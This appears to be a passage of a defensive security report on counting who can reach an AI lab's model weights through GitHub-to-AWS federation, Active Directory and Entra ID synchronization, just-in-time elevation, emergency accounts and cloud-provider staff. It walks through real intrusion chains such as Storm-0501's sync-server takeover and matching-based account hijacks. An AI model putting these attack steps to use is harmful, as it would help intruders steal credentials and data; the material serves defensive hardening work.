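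GitHub changed its default token subjects in 2026 because they identified the owner and repository only by name. If an organization gave up its name, someone else could register it and obtain tokens with the old owner's subjects. GitHub (2026) announced that subjects would also include permanent ID numbers for the owner and repository.

The first version of the new subject format joined each name to its number with a hyphen, which organization names can also contain. BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats* explains how an attacker could register an organization whose old-format subject matched the one a victim would have after switching to the new format, then wait for the victim to switch. GitHub disabled the feature after the researcher reported the flaw, and the current format uses the @ symbol, which names can't contain.

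| Platform | Default in late 2026 | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Repositories created, renamed or transferred after July 15, 2026 include ID numbers; others do so only if the owner opts in | Which format each repository uses |
| AWS | New and edited trust policies need a subject condition that is more than a wildcard | Older policies, and wildcards inside the subject |
| Microsoft Entra ID | Existing trust settings still match repositories that use the old format | Whether each setting matches its repository's current format |

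Microsoft recommends moving to the new format for Entra ID, according to a notice copied in Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra*. The UK Ministry of Justice's *OIDC immutable subjects* warns the ministry's teams that each repository that switches needs a matching update in Entra ID. On Google Cloud, the customer writes the condition as an expression, and GitHub's example compares the entire subject.

The change can break a working pipeline, because if the lab renames its inference repository, the subject changes format and AWS rejects the next release. An engineer in a hurry may fix this with a wildcard that accepts both formats but also admits other repositories. Whoever maintains the graph should also confirm that the collector recognizes the new format, or the edge from the repository to the role could disappear.

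Two further measures help against overly broad policies. Customers on GitHub's enterprise cloud plan can have their tokens issued under a web address specific to their enterprise. If AWS trusts only that address, a role without a subject condition still rejects outsiders. AWS also logs the subject each time a job assumes a role. If the log shows a successful login from an organization the lab doesn't own, the role is almost certainly open to others.

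### Putting the repository in the graph

The path through the pipeline crosses from GitHub to AWS:

engineer → main branch → release workflow → deploy role → inference service → inference role → checkpoint

Twenty-five engineers at the lab can merge changes into the main branch, and the pipeline then releases those changes. Fifteen of these engineers are among the 40 researchers already counted, so the pipeline adds 10 people and one service role, the deploy role.

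These numbers apply if the deploy role's trust policy accepts only the main branch. If it accepts any branch, someone who can't merge could run an altered workflow under the deploy role from their own branch, so the lab would have to count everyone who can write to the repository. If it accepts the whole organization, the lab would have to count everyone who can write to any of its repositories, including an intern's practice repository.

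Several other kinds of control can lead to the deploy role:

- **Exceptions to branch rules.** The main branch may require a review before anyone merges, but some users may be able to bypass the rule, and repository administrators may be able to change it.
- **Packages and shared steps.** If the release job installs an outside package or runs a step that someone else maintains, that code can request the job's token. The package's maintainers, and anyone who steals their accounts, can therefore reach the deploy role.
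- **Build machines.** If the lab runs jobs on its own machines instead of GitHub's, the administrators of those machines can take the credentials while a job runs.

The lab can give each package its own node and report those paths separately, because counting every package maintainer as a person with access would make the total hard to use. It can also shorten the list of paths by installing packages in an earlier job and allowing only the release job to request tokens. Anyone who can edit the workflow can still restore the other jobs' permission to request them. The earlier job also prepares the program for release, so a malicious package could still alter the program.

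SpecterOps' GitHub collector covers much of this. According to its documentation, permission to write to a repository is necessary but not sufficient for changing a protected branch, so the tool computes who can actually change each branch after it collects the data. Its edge from GitHub to a cloud role starts at the repository, not at a branch, so for a role that accepts only the main branch, an engineer should make sure that path search excludes people who can write only to other branches. SpecterOps describes its research on GitHub attack paths as ongoing.

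A review of only one platform can't reveal the whole chain. The repository shows the 25 engineers and a workflow that mentions a role, but not what the role can do. AWS has the role's permissions and a trust policy that names a repository, but it doesn't list the GitHub users. Kohler makes the same point about GitHub and the login provider Okta. Each platform's administrators can configure it correctly while the connection between the two creates a path. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) adds that branch protections can look correct and still leave people with more control than the organization intended.

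### Intrusions, and what federation changed

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an intrusion that followed such a chain. In August 2025, attackers compromised nx, an open-source package for managing code, and used it to steal a GitHub token from a developer at another company. A group that Google calls UNC6426 used the token to enter the company's GitHub environment and, according to the research database Malpedia, extracted secrets from its pipelines. According to Google's account, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the group then used the trust between GitHub and AWS to enter the cloud, created a new administrator role, copied files from S3 storage and destroyed production data. It had full administrator permissions in less than 72 hours.

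A subject condition limited to the victim's organization would not have blocked this login, because the intruders were working inside that organization's GitHub environment. A narrower condition might have helped if the stolen account couldn't change the accepted branch. The pipeline's permission to create administrators, which most release jobs don't need, made the damage worse. If a pipeline at the example lab had that permission, an intruder could create a role that can read the bucket. The role could also decrypt the checkpoints if the key policy delegates to the account.

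Google Cloud also describes an attack by UNC4899, a North Korean group, on a cryptocurrency organization. The group abused DevOps workflows, broke out of privileged containers, and stole millions in cryptocurrency. In its summary, Google attributes the theft to those workflows and containers rather than to a pipeline's login, so the attack is weaker evidence about federation.

Stored keys can leak without an intrusion. A contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, exposed a GitHub repository containing a text file of privileged AWS keys for three of the agency's accounts, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious AI skills, compromised npm packages, and 100+ intentionally vulnerable AWS environments*.

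Federation largely removes this risk for pipelines, because there is no permanent key to leave in a file. Tafani-Dereeper recommends it despite the open roles he found. AWS also limits a role's temporary credentials to 12 hours, but an intruder who controls the pipeline can get new ones by running another job, and can create other access before the first ones expire, as UNC6426 did. Federation doesn't reduce the number of people who control the pipeline, so all 25 engineers remain in the lab's graph.

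The lab could require every release to go through one central workflow that only a few people can edit. GitHub can include the workflow's location in the subject, and AWS can check it there. AWS (2026) says it has also been able to check some of GitHub's other claims directly since February 2026, although GitHub's setup guide still says that AWS doesn't support custom claims. Requiring the central workflow would stop engineers from running their own workflows under the deploy role, but they could still merge code that makes the inference program copy the weights, and the central workflow would release it as usual.

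Requiring a second engineer to approve each merge addresses that problem. An attacker would then normally need to control two of the 25 engineers' accounts (300 possible pairs) or get a malicious change past an honest reviewer. Approval slows down urgent repairs, so teams often let some administrators skip it. Any one of those administrators' accounts is still enough to reach the weights.

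## Links between an on-premises directory and cloud accounts

The example lab's two storage administrators can download and decrypt any checkpoint. They sign in to AWS through Entra ID, and their passwords come from Active Directory, which runs on the lab's own servers. Someone who administers Active Directory can reset a storage administrator's password, wait for the change to reach Entra ID, and sign in to AWS as that administrator. Three people can do this, although none of them has any AWS permissions of their own.

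Many companies had Active Directory before they rented cloud services, and connected the two so that employees could keep one account. Microsoft's main program for this, Entra Connect Sync, runs on a company server and copies accounts to Entra ID. These synchronized accounts exist in both directories, unlike cloud-only accounts, which exist only in Entra ID.

### How each design passes control to the cloud

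Password-hash synchronization is the most common design. A hash is a scrambled form of a password that a system can use to check a login but can't easily reverse. The synchronization server reads the hashes from Active Directory, scrambles them again, and sends them to Entra ID, which checks logins itself. Anyone who can change a user's directory password can therefore change that user's cloud password too. The server has privileged access to both systems, so whoever controls it can move from either one to the other.

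With pass-through authentication, Entra ID sends each login to an agent on a company server, which checks the password against Active Directory and returns the result. Whoever controls that server can read passwords as they arrive, or approve a login even when the password is wrong.

With federation, Entra ID sends the user to the company's own login server. That server returns an assertion, a signed statement of who the user is. Anyone with the signing key can write an assertion for any user the server vouches for, and resetting passwords doesn't stop them. (A stolen signing key of Microsoft's own was central to Storm-0558, an intrusion discussed in a later section.)

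Single sign-on then signs the user in to AWS or Google Cloud from Entra ID, usually with another signed assertion. The receiving cloud matches the name or email address it receives to one of its own users and grants that user's access. An administrator of the sign-on application in Entra ID may be able to change which name Entra ID sends, and so sign in as someone else.

| Design | What controls the cloud accounts | Direction of control | Edges to draw |
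|---|---|---|---|
| Password-hash synchronization | The synchronization server and its account | Directory to Entra ID | Directory user to cloud user; server to every synchronized user |
| Pass-through authentication | The agent's server | Directory to Entra ID | Directory user to cloud user; server to every user who logs in through it |
| Federation | The signing key | Login server to Entra ID | Key to every federated user; server's administrators to the key |
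| Onward single sign-on | The Entra ID account and the sign-on application | Entra ID to AWS or Google Cloud | Cloud user to AWS role or Google account; application's administrators to every user it serves |

Control of a cloud account can also lead to control of a directory account. Password write-back, an optional feature, copies password changes from Entra ID to Active Directory. SpecterOps' *SyncedToADUser* describes the resulting traversable edge. A cloud help-desk worker who can reset passwords may therefore be able to take over directory accounts.

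BloodHound draws edges in both directions for each synchronized user. According to SpecterOps' *Hybrid Attack Paths, New Views* (2024), it relies on two fields from Entra ID: one shows that the user is synchronized and the other identifies the matching directory account. Neither field shows whether write-back is on, so the engineer should check that setting before trusting an edge from the cloud to the directory. For an edge from the directory to the cloud, SpecterOps' *SyncedToEntraUser* explains that a directory password may work in the cloud if the company uses password-hash synchronization, pass-through authentication or seamless single sign-on. If Entra ID also requires a second factor, the edge belongs only in the larger graph until the engineer knows whether an attacker could get past that check.

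### Paths lost between separate graphs

At the example lab, the path crosses three systems:

directory administrator → storage administrator's directory account → Entra ID account → AWS role → checkpoint

Separate reviews of the Active Directory, Entra ID and AWS graphs could each find nothing wrong. In the Active Directory graph, the storage administrators look like ordinary employees because they don't administer any directory servers. In the Entra ID graph, they are ordinary users who can open the AWS sign-on application. The AWS graph shows the role that can read checkpoints, and perhaps the names of the people assigned to it, but not the directory.

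BloodHound itself once had this gap. Its 2020 release could follow some paths between the two directories, but SpecterOps' *BloodHound (v5.14.0)* (2024) reports that Entra ID data had been separate from the rest of the graph since becoming fully supported in April 2022. BloodHound added edges between synchronized users in August 2024.

At the lab, only the two storage administrators have synchronized accounts, and signing in to these accounts currently takes just a password. The three directory administrators can take over both accounts, and so can the synchronization account, the service identity that updates users in Entra ID. The link therefore adds three people and one service identity to those who can reach the weights. If the help desk also administered the synchronization server, the lab would have to count help desk staff too.

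### Matching accounts across systems

To join the graphs, an engineer has to match each on-premises account to its cloud counterpart. Email addresses are convenient, but they can change when people change their names, and companies reuse them. A permanent identifier is safer, though it can fail too.

Some links between on-premises and cloud accounts are missing from the graph because the collector read only one of several directories, or because someone's name differs between systems. Other links leave no record to match, such as when an administrator uses the same password for an Active Directory account and a cloud-only account. Tenable's *Privileged Entra Account Synchronized With AD (Hybrid)* warns that a break-in to Active Directory can reveal that password, but a collector that reads only settings would show two unconnected accounts.

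According to Microsoft, if two users have the same sign-in name, Entra ID can hold back the duplicate and assign a temporary name. Matching accounts by name then fails until somebody resolves the conflict. A company can also synchronize one directory account to more than one tenant, so a program that stops at the first match will omit the edges to the other cloud accounts.

A match can also be stale. If a company deletes and recreates a directory user, the new user gets a new identifier, but the cloud account may still carry the old one. The edge then starts from a directory user that no longer exists. Dirteam's *Explained* (2020) notes that synchronizing a user within 30 days of deleting the cloud account may restore the deleted account instead of creating a new one.

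An engineer can find many of these errors by listing every account with no match or more than one, then asking someone who knows the staff about them. Since May 2026, Microsoft has also offered reports of accounts that exist in a connected application but were not assigned to it through Entra ID.

### When a match takes over an account

When a directory user first syncs to Entra ID, Entra ID tries to match the user to an existing cloud account, and a wrong match can give the wrong person control of that account. It first tries a hard match, which compares a permanent identifier from the directory with one stored on existing cloud accounts. If that fails, it tries a soft match on the sign-in name or main email address. According to Microsoft, a successful match puts the cloud account under the directory's management and overwrites its details with the directory's values, including the password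 if password-hash synchronization is in use.

Someone who can create directory users could therefore take over a cloud-only account by creating a user that matches it. Nahum, writing for the security company Semperis, found that hard matching could also give an attacker with certain privileges control of any synchronized account, including that of an active Global Administrator, who controls the whole tenant. In his tests, the attack could still succeed after customers followed Microsoft's updated advice.

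Before July 2026, Entra ID already blocked matches by default between directory users and cloud accounts that hold an administrator role. EntraDiff's *Configure Microsoft Entra Connect for an existing tenant* (2026) describes protections, introduced from July 1, 2026, that can block a hard match if the cloud account holds a privileged Entra role, is eligible for one, or is already linked to a directory user. Microsoft planned to finish the rollout by late September, according to a notice reproduced on itelio's website.

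The role-based protections don't cover an account whose privileges are in another cloud. The lab's 40 researchers have cloud-only accounts without privileged Entra roles, but they can reach checkpoints through AWS. A directory administrator might be able to take over one of these accounts by soft match. Microsoft provides a setting to block each kind of match and recommends using both except during a planned migration. If the lab leaves matching on, the count stays the same because it already includes the directory administrators, but they gain many more routes to the weights.

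### Storm-0501's move from a directory to Azure

Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that extorts money. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes the group's attack on a large company whose subsidiaries had their own Active Directory domains and, in some cases, their own tenants. The description starts when the intruders already had administrator rights in one domain.

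The attackers took over a synchronization server that the company's endpoint security software didn't cover. They used the server's synchronization account to run AzureHound and map the first tenant. They then tried to sign in as several privileged users, apparently with valid passwords, but a second-factor requirement and other login rules stopped them.

The intruders moved through connected domains to another synchronization server, which served a second tenant. There they found a synchronized account that was used by software, held the Global Administrator role, and had no second factor registered. They reset its directory password, and routine synchronization copied the new password to Entra ID. When they signed in, Entra ID prompted them to register a second factor, and they registered one they controlled.

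The attackers still couldn't log in to the Azure portal, which required a machine joined to both Active Directory and Entra ID. They tried different company machines until they found a server that qualified. As Global Administrator, they made themselves owners of every Azure subscription they could reach, obtained storage account keys, and copied the data out. They then deleted much of the stored data and many of the backups, and demanded a ransom. If an AI developer had kept checkpoints in those storage accounts, the attackers would have been able to copy its model weights the same way.

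| Edge | Control that could have removed it |
|---|---|
| Directory administrator to synchronization server | Separate, tightly restricted administration of the server |
| Server to synchronization account | Credentials held in the server's security chip, with logins accepted only from known addresses |
| First domain to second domain | No administrator accounts with power in both |
| Directory account to Global Administrator | A cloud-only administrator account |
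| Password to a complete login | A second factor registered beforehand |
| Company machine to Azure portal | Portal access only from dedicated administrator machines |
| Global Administrator to all subscriptions | None, because the role can grant itself this access; the company could only reduce the number of holders |
| Subscription owner to storage keys | Storage accounts with key access turned off, though an owner can turn it back on |

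Microsoft recommends the controls on the synchronization account, the administrator account and the second factor. The other controls follow from the attack path. Login rules in the first tenant stopped intruders who seem to have had the right passwords, which is some evidence that such rules work. A cloud-only administrator account would have prevented the password reset that gave the intruders access to the second tenant, although they might have found another route.

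The attackers also added an edge to the graph by making the victim's tenant trust a login domain they controlled, which let them create login assertions for almost any user. Changing the compromised administrator's password would not have removed this access. Microsoft advises customers to turn on a setting that rejects such assertions for users outside federated domains.

SpecterOps' *Applying Attack Path Management to Identity Security* argues that the usual security products missed the path because each covered only part of it. Cloud permission tools, for example, didn't connect weaknesses in the directory to a takeover of the tenant. SpecterOps reports no test in which its own product found the path beforehand, but Microsoft's account supports the general point because it describes separate tenants with uneven security coverage.

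### Microsoft's changes to synchronization

In August 2024 Microsoft cut the Entra role of the synchronization account from 48 listed permissions to one. The old permissions let the account add credentials to applications and then act as those applications, so the change removed those edges from the attack path graph. Tenable's *Despite Recent Security Hardening, Entra ID Synchronization Feature Remains Open for Abuse* reports that a test account with only this role could still reset a synchronized user's password, because the synchronization service grants that power without listing it as a permission. That power no longer extends to cloud-only users.

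Entra ID doesn't label the role as privileged or show it on its administration pages, so an auditor who lists only privileged roles will miss an account that can take over both of the lab's storage administrator accounts. Storm-0501 reset the password in the on-premises directory, so cutting the role's permissions wouldn't have blocked that step of its attack.

Microsoft also introduced a dedicated application for synchronization. Tenable found that any other application with the same permission could reset synchronized users' passwords, so the graph needs edges from those applications too. Microsoft said that versions of Entra Connect Sync older than 2.5.79.0, released in May 2025, would stop working on September 30, 2026. Newer versions can log in as an application instead of a user account. After an upgrade, an engineer should check that the graph shows the server's current synchronization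 identity.

In its May 2026 release notes, Microsoft announced that an authorized cloud administrator would have to sign in and approve changes to synchronization settings. It also planned to start notifying customers in July about moving to Entra Cloud Sync, beginning with those with simple configurations. Cloud Sync runs more of the synchronization in Microsoft's cloud, but the on-premises directory still supplies the users and passwords, so the edges from directory accounts remain in the graph.

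### Closing the lab's path

The lab can give its storage administrators cloud-only accounts for work on AWS, with different passwords from their everyday accounts. Since January 2026, Microsoft has also let customers convert a synchronized user to a cloud-managed one, so the lab wouldn't have to create new accounts. The lab should block both kinds of matching at the same time, or a directory administrator could try to bring the accounts back under the directory's control.

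If cloud administrators sign in to AWS from laptops that Active Directory manages, a directory administrator can take over a laptop and use its open AWS session. The lab therefore needs separate machines for this work that the directory doesn't manage. It also needs a way to close cloud-only accounts when people leave, because disabling someone's directory account will no longer close their cloud account.

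Companies that keep synchronizing accounts should protect their synchronization servers, pass-through agents and federation servers as strictly as the servers that run Active Directory. This includes limiting who can run the virtual machine hosts, restore the backups or manage the software that installs updates, since anyone with that access may be able to take over the servers. SpecterOps recommends that customers start by removing attack paths to these servers and replacing the synchronization credentials.

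A physical security key or passkey gives further protection. It works only with the genuine login site, so a fake page can't capture a reusable login. It also means that a new password alone isn't enough to sign in. Storage administrators have to register their keys before an intruder can register one. The graph should also include an edge to the account from anyone who can replace a lost key. If the company uses federation, Entra ID should check the second factor itself rather than rely on the login server to confirm it. Even then, an attacker may be able to steal a session after login.

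If the lab gave both storage administrators cloud-only accounts and separate machines, and blocked matching, the count would no longer include the three directory administrators or the synchronization account. The lab would then have no synchronized accounts, so it could also shut down the synchronization server.

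## Temporary privileges, short-lived credentials and emergency accounts

Twelve people at the example lab can become platform administrators, who run its Entra ID tenant and AWS accounts. A platform administrator can edit the evaluation role's trust policy, act as that role and copy a checkpoint. Each of the 12 requests these powers when there is work to do and loses them afterwards, an arrangement called just-in-time elevation. Each person uses the powers for about two hours a week.

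A graph built from a snapshot of data collected at one time can miss temporary privileges. Most snapshots will show none of the 12 as an administrator, although any of them could become one later that day.

### Eligible and active assignments

Privileged Identity Management (PIM) is Microsoft's service for just-in-time elevation. An active assignment lets a user use a role immediately, while an eligible assignment requires the user to activate the role first. Activation can involve a second factor, a written reason or someone's approval. Microsoft says both kinds of assignment give the same access and differ only because some people don't need it all the time. According to Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Identity Management*, a customer can set the maximum length of an activation from one to 24 hours.

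A week has 168 hours. If each of the lab's 12 people is active for two of them, the average number of active administrators in a random snapshot is:

12 × 2 / 168 ≈ 0.14

If the 12 eligible people each activate the role for two hours a week, independently, the chance that a snapshot shows none of them is (166/168)<sup>12</sup>, or about 87%. If all the activations fall within a 40-hour working week, a snapshot taken during those hours still shows nobody about 54% of the time, and one taken at night never shows anyone. Collecting more often would catch more activations but could still miss someone who rarely needs the role, whereas reading the eligible assignments finds all 12 at once.

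Just-in-time elevation protects against an attacker who has access only briefly. Someone who steals one engineer's session at a random moment has about a 1.2% chance of finding the role active, but an attacker who keeps control of the account for a week will probably see the engineer activate the role.

### How the three platforms record eligibility

| | Microsoft Entra ID and Azure | AWS | Google Cloud |
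|---|---|---|---|
| Where eligibility is | An eligible assignment in PIM | Permission to assume a role, or the records of a separate approval tool | An entitlement in Privileged Access Manager |
| What appears during elevation | An active role assignment or group membership | A role session, or a temporary single sign-on assignment | A temporary grant in an allow policy |
| Who can change the rules | Certain administrators, depending on the role | Whoever can edit the trust policy or run the approval tool | Whoever can edit the entitlement |

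AWS role sessions expire, but the permission to start another one remains, and an AWS graph already shows that permission as an edge. Companies that want an approval step often add a separate tool, which gives a person a single sign-on assignment and removes it when the time is up. The tool keeps the list of eligible people in its own records. AWSHound reads neither those records nor the single sign-on assignments, so it can miss even an administrator whose access is active during collection.

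In Google Cloud, an entitlement specifies who may request which roles, for how long, and whether someone has to approve the request. A collector that reads only allow policies will find active grants but miss the people who could request one.

Like a job scheduler, a separate approval tool needs an edge to every role it can grant. Anyone who can change the tool's code or settings needs the same edges, even if that person isn't eligible for any role.

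The example lab uses PIM to control membership of an Entra ID group. The path to the weights is:

eligible engineer → administrators group → AWS administrator role → evaluation role → checkpoint

According to Microsoft's *Assign eligibility for a group in Privileged Identity Management*, people can be eligible to own a group as well as to join it. An owner may be able to add other members, so the graph needs edges for eligible owners too.

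### Drawing eligibility and approval

The simplest way to model role eligibility is to draw a traversable edge from each eligible person to the role. BloodHound has collected eligible assignments and approvers since version 7.6, and it treats anyone eligible for a top-level role as a top-level target too. SpecterOps notes that its Azure collector needs an additional read permission to collect this data. If the lab hasn't granted it, the edges will be missing.

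The engineer should also test whether path search follows these edges by searching from a user known to be eligible for a role. Kohler (2025) says in *BloodHound v8* that BloodHound finds paths through eligible assignments even when the role is inactive, but as of March 2026, SpecterOps listed neither the eligibility edge nor the approval edge among BloodHound's traversable edges. The engineer should repeat the test for eligible group members and for Azure resource roles, because SpecterOps describes the approval edge only for Entra ID roles.

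Approval makes the edge conditional. A customer can name several people or groups as approvers, and Microsoft gives them 24 hours to respond before the request expires. Any one of them can approve it, according to Practical 365's *Don’t Assign Privileged Roles without Oversight*. To activate the role, an attacker therefore needs to control both an eligible account *e* and a different account *a* that belongs to an approver.

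At the example lab, the 12 account holders approve each other's requests, so there are 66 possible pairs of accounts. The engineer's search has to check that the attacker can reach two different accounts. Each of the 12 accounts is both eligible and an approver, so a search for everyone who can reach an eligible account and an approver would include people who can reach only one account.

| What the attacker controls | Can they become a platform administrator? |
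|---|---|
| An eligible account, with no approval rule | Yes, if they can pass any second-factor check |
| An eligible account, with independent approval | Only by waiting for a real activation or deceiving an approver |
| An eligible account and a different approver's account | Yes, with the same second-factor condition |
| An account that can approve but isn't eligible | No, because someone eligible has to make the request |
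| An active account that can change the approval rule | Yes |

Kohler lists self-approval among the weaknesses that make elevation easy to abuse. PIM prevents the simplest form of it. Microsoft's *Approve activation requests for group members and owners* says that approvers can't approve their own requests and that service principals can't approve any. But someone with both an everyday account and an administrator account might request with one and approve with the other. A help-desk worker who can reset the passwords of two of the 12 could also request as one and approve as the other, unless a second factor stops them. Approval is independent only if no one person controls both accounts, which a path search can test.

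Some people can avoid approval by changing the rule that requires it. For Entra ID roles, Microsoft lets anyone with at least the Privileged Role Administrator role do this. For Azure resources, an Owner or User Access Administrator can do it, according to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*. The rule applies to every assignment of a role, so turning off approval for one urgent job turns it off for everyone eligible for that role.

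At the example lab, only platform administrators can change the rule, so this adds nobody to the count. However, an administrator who gets one activation approved can then remove the approval requirement from all later ones.

Approval also doesn't stop an attacker who waits. Kohler describes four stages of PIM use, from permanent privileges to a well-configured system in which an intruder on someone's machine can't activate a role without passing the second-factor check. But SpecterOps points out that an attacker who has compromised an eligible user can also use a role the user has already activated. After the engineer passes the check and gets approval, the intruder uses the open session. The lab should therefore keep all 12 eligibility edges in the larger graph, however strict its approval rule.

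Kohler says most organizations misconfigure PIM or apply it inconsistently, but he gives no figures. In May 2026, SpecterOps made individual cases easier to check by adding a list of eligible roles and approval rights to BloodHound's display for each user or group.

### What short credential lifetimes limit

Just-in-time elevation limits how long a person has a role, and a stolen copy of a credential stops working when the credential expires. AWS role credentials can last up to 12 hours, or up to one hour if one role assumes another. A thief who finds expired credentials in an old log or backup can't use them, which is a major advantage over permanent keys.

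A short lifetime gives less protection against someone who steals a working credential. At 10 gigabits per second, copying a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes, so a one-hour credential gives a thief more than enough time unless the lab limits how fast data can leave.

Short credential lifetimes give almost no protection against an attacker who controls the identity or machine that obtains the credentials. Malicious code in a training job, as in a build pipeline, can get new credentials whenever the old ones expire, so the edge from the job to the training role remains whether credentials last one hour or twelve. The lab can cancel a role's existing sessions by denying requests that use credentials issued before a certain time, but it also has to remove the intruder from the job, or the intruder can get new credentials that work.

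AWS sessions can outlast the activation in which they started. If the lab allows eight-hour sessions, someone who opens one in the last minute of a two-hour activation can keep administrator access for almost eight more hours. The two hours a week in the calculation above would then understate how long an intruder could use the role each week. Shorter sessions reduce this gap, but administrators have to sign in more often during long jobs.

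If an administrator uses a brief activation to create a role or widen a trust policy, snapshots taken after the activation ends will show the change but not the activation.

### Login sessions measured over time

Active Directory graphs have a similar problem with session edges, which run from machines to logged-in users. *Optimizing Cyber Defense in Dynamic Active Directories through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models each edge as on or off in a given snapshot, depending on when the user signs in and out.

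*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) analyzes 102 days of logins at an unnamed organization with 270 users and 338 computers. The 14,249 sessions involved only 1,015 different user-computer pairs. A typical employee's session lasted about eight hours. If every session had lasted that long, about 47 would have been open at once on average, so a typical snapshot would have shown less than 5% of the pairs.

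New pairs kept appearing throughout the period. Sessions also tended to rise and fall together, and about 64% of the session edges had a pattern closely correlated with that of at least one other edge. Activations probably cluster at the example lab too, because several administrators may activate their roles during the same incident. The average would still be 0.14 active administrators per snapshot, but more than 87% of snapshots would probably show none.

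Ngo also tested how much a defender loses by planning from one snapshot. In an artificial network where session edges switched on and off at random, the defender placed a limited number of decoy machines to block routes to the domain administrator. The simulated attacker could recognize and avoid decoys. With a plan based on one snapshot, an average of 97% of the starting accounts could still reach the administrator. A plan based on 50 snapshots reduced this to 89%, which matched Ngo's estimate of the best possible result. Both figures are high partly because the network had so many sessions.

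An attacker doesn't need all the edges in a path to exist at once. They can take over a machine on Monday and wait for an administrator to log in to it on Thursday. A path of *k* edges works if the attacker can use them in order, at times

t<sub>1</sub> ≤ t<sub>2</sub> ≤ … ≤ t<sub>k</sub>

where each edge exists at its own time. An engineer can merge many snapshots into one graph to find such paths. The merged graph will also contain some false paths, whose later edges disappeared before the earlier ones appeared. In Ngo's data each pair had 14 sessions on average, so many edges that appear in the wrong order once will appear in the right order later. Rare logins may not recur.

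### Emergency accounts

Just-in-time elevation can fail when a company urgently needs it. A mistake in a login rule can lock out every administrator, or a request may arrive at night when no approver is available. Companies therefore keep break-glass accounts, powerful accounts reserved for emergencies. According to Microsoft, PIM also prevents customers from removing the last active Global Administrator assignment, so at least one account must hold that role without activating it.

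The example lab has two emergency accounts with permanent platform administrator rights. Both are exempt from the login rules that could lock out everyone else, and neither needs approval. An intruder who obtains the credentials for one of them therefore faces fewer obstacles than with any of the 12 eligible accounts.

An emergency account's exemption shouldn't leave a password as its only protection. Each account can have its own physical security key, which doesn't depend on an employee's phone. Microsoft now requires a second factor to sign in to its main administration portals, even for emergency accounts. Staff should register the keys when they create the accounts, because otherwise an intruder could register one first, as Storm-0501 did.

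The cloud's settings show the emergency accounts but not who can open the safe that holds their keys. The engineer has to ask, then add an edge from each of those people to the accounts. If one person holds the key and another holds its PIN, neither can sign in alone, so the graph should treat them as a pair, like a requester and an approver. At the example lab, everyone with access to the safes is among the 12.

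Any login to an emergency account outside a planned test should alert the security team immediately. The alert should run on a system that platform administrators don't control, so that they can't turn it off. Despite the alert, the edge from the account to the weights stays in the graph, because an intruder could copy a checkpoint before anyone responds.

The lab should test its emergency accounts on a schedule and whenever someone with access to a safe leaves. A test should confirm that the login works, that the account still has the permissions it needs and that someone responds to the alarm. It may also show that the account depends on the system it is supposed to replace. Both of the lab's emergency accounts reach AWS through Entra ID, so neither could reach AWS during an Entra ID outage. An account that signs in to AWS directly would solve this, but the lab would then have another permanent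 administrator account to protect.

Five of the 12 eligible people are pipeline engineers the lab has already counted, so temporary and emergency access adds seven people and two emergency accounts to those that can reach the weights.

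## Access by the cloud provider's own staff and systems

So far the example lab's graph contains only what the lab can collect or learn by asking its own staff. But Amazon runs the storage that holds the checkpoints, the service that decrypts them and the machines that load them. The Amazon employees who look after these systems don't appear in any list of users or roles that a collector reads. The lab also relies on Microsoft, whose Entra ID signs staff in to AWS, and on GitHub, whose tokens let the release pipeline assume the deploy role.

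A hidden node is a party that has access but doesn't appear in the data a customer can collect. An engineer has to add hidden nodes by hand and decide what to assume about each.

### Provider-side routes and how to record them

Support staff may open a customer's data while fixing a fault. Operators maintain the storage systems and the hosts, the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. The key-management service could decrypt anything encrypted under a key it holds. Data center staff can touch the machines and disks.

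Identity signing systems reach furthest. AWS accepts a release job's token because GitHub signed it, so anyone who controlled GitHub's signing keys could write a token with whatever subject the deploy role requires. Even the strictest trust policy would accept it. (A stolen Microsoft signing key did comparable damage in the Storm-0558 intrusion, which a later section covers.)

If the lab had bought its Microsoft licenses through a reseller that also administered its tenant, the tenant's settings would show which permissions the lab had delegated to the reseller, but not which of the reseller's employees could use them.

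For each hidden node, the engineer writes down the assumption that would make the route unusable, the control that is supposed to make the assumption true, and the evidence for it:

| Hidden node | Assumption | Control | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff | They open the lab's data only with its approval | Customer approval of support access | A log of requests, and the provider's list of exceptions |
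| Host operators | They can't log in to a host or read its memory | A design without operator access | The provider's statement, and an outside review |
| Storage operators | They can't read checkpoints | Client-side encryption, or a design without operator access | A statement that names the storage service |
| Key-management service | It decrypts only for principals that the lab has authorized | A key held outside the cloud | The outside key system's own log |
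| Identity signing system | It vouches only for the right user or job | Access to weights that doesn't depend on one signer | The provider's security advisories, and the lab's login logs |
| People with physical access | They can't extract weights from a running machine | Data center security, confidential computing | Audit reports, and hardware attestations |
| Reseller | It uses its permissions only for agreed work | Narrow permissions that expire | The tenant's settings, and a list of the reseller's staff |

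Each entry also needs a date, because providers change their systems. The edges go in the larger graph, which keeps every access the engineer can't rule out. If a provider later announces a flaw, the engineer can find the assumption it breaks, search from its node and see which copies of the weights the flaw exposed. A single "Amazon" node with an edge to everything would be quicker to draw, but it wouldn't reflect which controls the lab bought.

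The lab doesn't know how many provider staff these nodes represent, so it records them as a separate class of unknown size, beside the people and service identities it can count. Entering zero would be wrong, and adding a guess would make the rest of the count harder to check.

### Approval, logs and outside keys

A control on provider access can be sound and still leave the weights readable on the provider's machines, so the engineer should check where decryption happens under each control.

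| Control | Where the weights become readable | Route it narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Customer approval | In the storage service and on the host | Support staff |
| Access logs | In the storage service and on the host | None, though they may reveal misuse |
| Key held outside the cloud | In the storage service and on the host, once the outside system agrees | Key-management service |
| Client-side encryption | On the machine that loads the weights | Storage operators |
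| Host design without operator access | In the virtual machine's memory | Host operators |
| Confidential computing | In memory that the hardware protects | Host operators, and perhaps people with physical access |

**Customer approval.** Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google Cloud's Access Approval let the customer approve or reject a support engineer's request to open its data. Both apply to access through the provider's support process, and both have exceptions that the lab should read before relying on either product. Someone who took over a platform administrator's account at the lab might open a support case and then approve the engineer's request for access, so the graph needs an edge from anyone who can approve these requests.

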